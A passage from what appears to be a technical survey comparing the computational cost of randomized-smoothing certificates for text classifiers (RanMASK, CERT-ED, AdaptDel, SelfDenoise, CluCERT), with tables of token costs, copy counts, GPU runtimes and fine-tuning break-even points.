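where n is the number of noisy copies, the terms in brackets are the costs for one copy, T is the cost of training, and Q is the number of answers the trained model will give. The arithmetic that turns votes into a radius hardly matters. Even for *AdaptDel*, whose certificate has to check many combinations of edits, Huang and colleagues found that it took less than 5% of the running time.

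### Reading a text and writing one

A language model processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel in one pass, but it generates output one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass. Labelling a 40-word article takes one pass to read it and a token or two of output, while filling in its masked words means generating about 50 tokens in sequence. SelfDenoise also used beam search with two beams, which tracks two candidate sentences at once and roughly doubles the computation for generating text.

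The table estimates the cost of processing 500 copies of a 40-word article with 90% of its words masked. The language-model rows use the AG News prompts from *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. The classification prompt has about 350 tokens, mostly in its four sample articles, and the fill-in prompt has about 100. The estimate assumes 1.3 tokens per word and four tokens for each [MASK] string in a chat model. The prices are illustrative: $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written and $2 per GPU hour. The last column leaves out the cost of reading the fixed instructions.

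| Method | Tokens read per copy | Tokens written per copy | 500 copies | 500 copies, instructions free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 43 | 0 | $0.0002 | $0.0002 |
| Unmodified language model, masks left in | 500 | 1 | $0.25 | $0.08 |
| Unmodified language model, masks removed | 355 | 1 | $0.18 | $0.005 |
| Self-denoising, masks filled | 650 | 51 | $0.45 | $0.23 |
| Synonym filling | 400 | 1 | $0.20 | $0.03 |

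Self-denoising takes less than twice as much computation as direct classification if the model processes the instructions every time, because they make up most of the input. Excluding the instructions, it takes about three times as much computation as classifying the text with the masks left in and 45 times as much as classifying it with the masks removed. Over half of that computation goes to generating the denoised sentence.

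Removing the masks takes the least computation of the ways to use an unmodified model, because 36 [MASK] strings take up more tokens than the original article. SelfDenoise's valid certificates all came from removal, so they should have taken slightly less computation than the RanMASK baseline's at the same mask rate.

Synonym filling avoids writing a sentence for each copy, but it requires other computation that the table omits. *CluCERT* queries the language model several times to rank the words of each text, which adds little when spread over 500 copies. It also runs BERT on every filled copy to compare its meaning with the original. This check probably takes about as much computation as the fine-tuned encoder's entire classification.

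### How many copies a radius needs

Even a base classifier that makes no mistakes needs many copies of the input to certify a high vote share. A classifier with vote share p labels all n independent copies correctly with probability pⁿ. If all n copies agree, the 95% confidence lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this probability is 5%. The bound is about 0.970 for 100 copies, 0.994 for 500 and 0.9994 for 5,000.

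The following are the smallest samples that can certify each radius for the 40-word text with four visible words, assuming that every copy gets the correct label.

| Certified words | Vote share must exceed | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 401 |

The sixth word takes ten times as many copies as the fifth because its threshold is so close to 1. With 500 copies, every label must be correct, since a single wrong one lowers the bound to about 0.991, which is below the threshold. With 5,000 copies, about 27 labels can be wrong and the text still qualifies.

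At smaller radii, a large sample often certifies no more words than a moderate one. Suppose the base classifier labels 95% of the copies correctly. With 100 copies, the lower bound is about 0.898, which certifies four words. With 400, it is about 0.928, which certifies five. With 5,000, it rises to about 0.945, but the radius is still five.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for models that take images and text as input. The usual advice for image certificates is to draw 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. Their analysis shows that using a hundredth or a thousandth of that number reduces certified radius and accuracy only slightly. They add Gaussian noise only to the image and leave noise on words and characters to future work.

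Sample sizes in the text experiments range from 500 copies for SelfDenoise to a million for Chen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. Radii from different papers therefore differ partly because of how much computation each team could run.

### Predicting takes fewer copies than certifying

An operator who only wants the winning label does not need a tight bound on the vote share. *CERT-ED* used 100 copies per prediction in its attack experiments, compared with 5,000 to predict and certify. SelfDenoise used only ten copies for each vote against harmful requests.

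A vote over 100 copies is reliable when the vote share is high. At a share of 0.95, the chance of a wrong majority is negligible. But an attack can push the share close to one half without breaking the guarantee. A 40-word text with a vote share of 0.80 has a certified radius of three words, and a worst-case attack on three words lowers the share to about 0.523. The ideal smoothed classifier, which counts every possible copy, would still return the right label, but a vote over 100 random copies would lose or tie more than a third of the time if all the wrong votes went to one rival. With 5,000 copies, that risk falls below 0.1%.

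The certificate describes the ideal classifier, so an operator who certifies with thousands of copies but deploys with 100 does not get the full protection of the certified radius. One compromise is to start with 100 copies and draw more only when the vote is close. Another is the rule that *CluCERT* takes from the image literature, which returns no answer unless a statistical test shows a clear winner. Abstaining prevents most wrong answers, but it may let an attacker force the system to give no answer.

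### Measured running times

Huang and colleagues timed their experiments on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 5,000 copies of each text. The table gives the average seconds per certified text, including overheads. RanMASK hides 90% of the words, CERT-ED deletes 90%, and AdaptDel deletes at least 90%.

| Dataset | Average words | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
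|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 4.0 | 2.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Yelp | 134 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| IMDB | 231 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| LUN | 270 | 14.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| SatNews | 385 | 17.8 | 5.8 | not reported | not reported |

Deletion is about three times as fast as masking on average, because RoBERTa processes every [MASK] symbol but not deleted words. On AG News, it is only 1.7 times as fast, even though deletion leaves about a tenth of the words in each copy. Fixed overhead, such as preparing each copy and starting each batch, probably takes most of the time on texts this short.

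Differences of a second or less between the deletion methods may not mean much. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel is slower than CERT-ED in the table, but it was 20% faster in a separate benchmark on the same dataset with identical batch sizes.

With RanMASK, one GPU can certify an AG News article in four seconds, or about 900 articles an hour. That is fast enough for an audit or a moderate stream of texts, but it takes 5,000 times as much computation as classifying each article once.

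Comparable timings for language models are scarce. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* gives none, but its limitations section says that both prediction and certification are time-consuming. It attributes this mainly to estimating the vote share, which every smoothing method has to do, and adds that self-denoising requires further computation. It suggests distributing the work over many machines or developing language models specifically for denoising.

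*CluCERT* estimates how long each stage takes to produce 1,000 samples for one input, and puts its overall speed-up over SelfDenoise at about 6.8 times. It attributes most of this to looking up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. The comparison applies to SelfDenoise when it fills in the masks. When SelfDenoise removes the masks instead, it generates no sentence, so a lookup would save little time. The lookup also depends on the hidden words, which undermines *CluCERT*'s certificate.

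### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Prompting needs no training, while RanMASK needs a separate model for each mask rate. For AG News at a 90% rate, Huang and colleagues trained the masking model for 105 passes through the data at 476 seconds each, or 13.9 hours. The deletion model took 6.4 hours, less than the 9.3 hours for an ordinary classifier trained on intact text, because its inputs were much shorter. An engineer who was going to train a classifier anyway can therefore prepare it for deletion without using more computing time.

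Training takes far less time on small datasets. On SpamAssassin, with 2,152 training emails, the masking model took about half an hour to train and the deletion model less than nine minutes.

AdaptDel+ also has to search for its deletion rates after training. On IMDB, training took 2.8 hours and the search took 12 hours. Both are done only once, so they count toward T.

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper once the savings on each answer have covered the cost of training. The break-even number of answers is

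Q = T / (cost of a prompted answer − cost of a fine-tuned answer).

At the illustrative price of $2 an hour, 13.9 hours of training cost about $28. The table uses this figure and the earlier costs for 500 copies.

| Alternative to fine-tuning | Break-even, paying for instructions | Break-even, instructions free |
|---|---|---|
| Masks left in | 110 articles | 360 articles |
| Masks removed | 150 articles | 5,800 articles |
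| Masks filled by the same model | 60 articles | 120 articles |
| Synonym filling | 140 articles | 1,000 articles |

With 5,000 copies per article, each break-even point comes ten times sooner. Training three models for three mask rates would triple the break-even points. Different prices would also change them, but the encoder's running cost is so low that it barely affects them.

These figures leave out the price of labelled data, which could matter much more than the GPU time. The AG News models were trained on 108,000 labelled articles. If each label cost five cents, the labels would cost $5,400, and fine-tuning would become cheaper than prompting a model with the masks left in only after about 21,000 articles had been certified. Prompting therefore makes most sense for a new task with few labels or a small number of texts to certify. For a steady stream of texts on a task that already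 has labels, fine-tuning is cheaper, and the AG News results suggest that it also certifies more words.

Experiments on images support the same conclusion. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to handle noisy images directly instead of placing a diffusion denoiser in front of a classifier. They report better results than classical smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

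### Ways to cut the cost

The noisy copies of a text do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process many at once in a batch. Huang and colleagues ran 4,096 copies in 16 batches of 256 in their benchmark. Batching doesn't affect the certificate, and they also used it while certifying.

A server can cache the fixed instructions in a prompt, processing them once and reusing the result for every copy of the text. This works if the instructions come before the text, as they do in SelfDenoise's prompts. Caching should not change the model's answers, so it should not change the certificate either. No paper described here reports using such a cache in its text experiments, although it could remove most of the computation needed to process the prompts.

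At very high mask rates, a short text has so few possible masked copies that classifying all of them takes less computation than classifying thousands of random samples. With two words left visible, a 40-word text has 780 copies and a 20-word text has 190. Classifying every copy also gives the exact vote share, so no confidence bound is needed. *(De)Randomized Smoothing* used the same idea for images, but the text experiments all relied on random samples. The method requires a deterministic base classifier, which rules out denoisers that make random choices.

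An operator could stop drawing copies early, once the radius is large enough. Checking the ordinary confidence bound after every copy would break the guarantee, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. A simple remedy is to plan two checks and allow each a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. With 95 correct labels out of 100, the stricter bound is about 0.887, still high enough to certify four words in the 40-word example. An operator who needs only four words could stop there and skip the other 4,900 copies. Voráček constructs bounds that allow checking at any time, and tests them on images. The text papers all use fixed sample sizes.

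A denoiser like BERT is far smaller than a chat model and can predict all the gaps in a text in one pass. Placing one in front of a fine-tuned encoder of similar size roughly doubles the computation, which is still a small fraction of what self-denoising requires. Gietz and Kalita certified such a system, but only at mask rates up to 70%.

A small model can also replace a large one as the judge of free-form answers. When a model writes a reply instead of a label, each copy needs a second model call to decide, for example, whether the reply is harmful. Seferis and colleagues prove that the usual lower bound still holds if the judge errs less than half the time and is equally likely to err in either direction.

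A diffusion language model can use parallel decoding, which fills several gaps in each round instead of writing one word at a time. Filling 36 gaps in four rounds would take four passes instead of about 50. But each pass normally processes the whole text again, so the total computation may not fall. Words chosen in the same round also may not fit together. The saving is smaller when thousands of copies already keep the GPU busy. Chen and colleagues certified requests with a diffusion denoiser but did not measure the time saved by parallel decoding.
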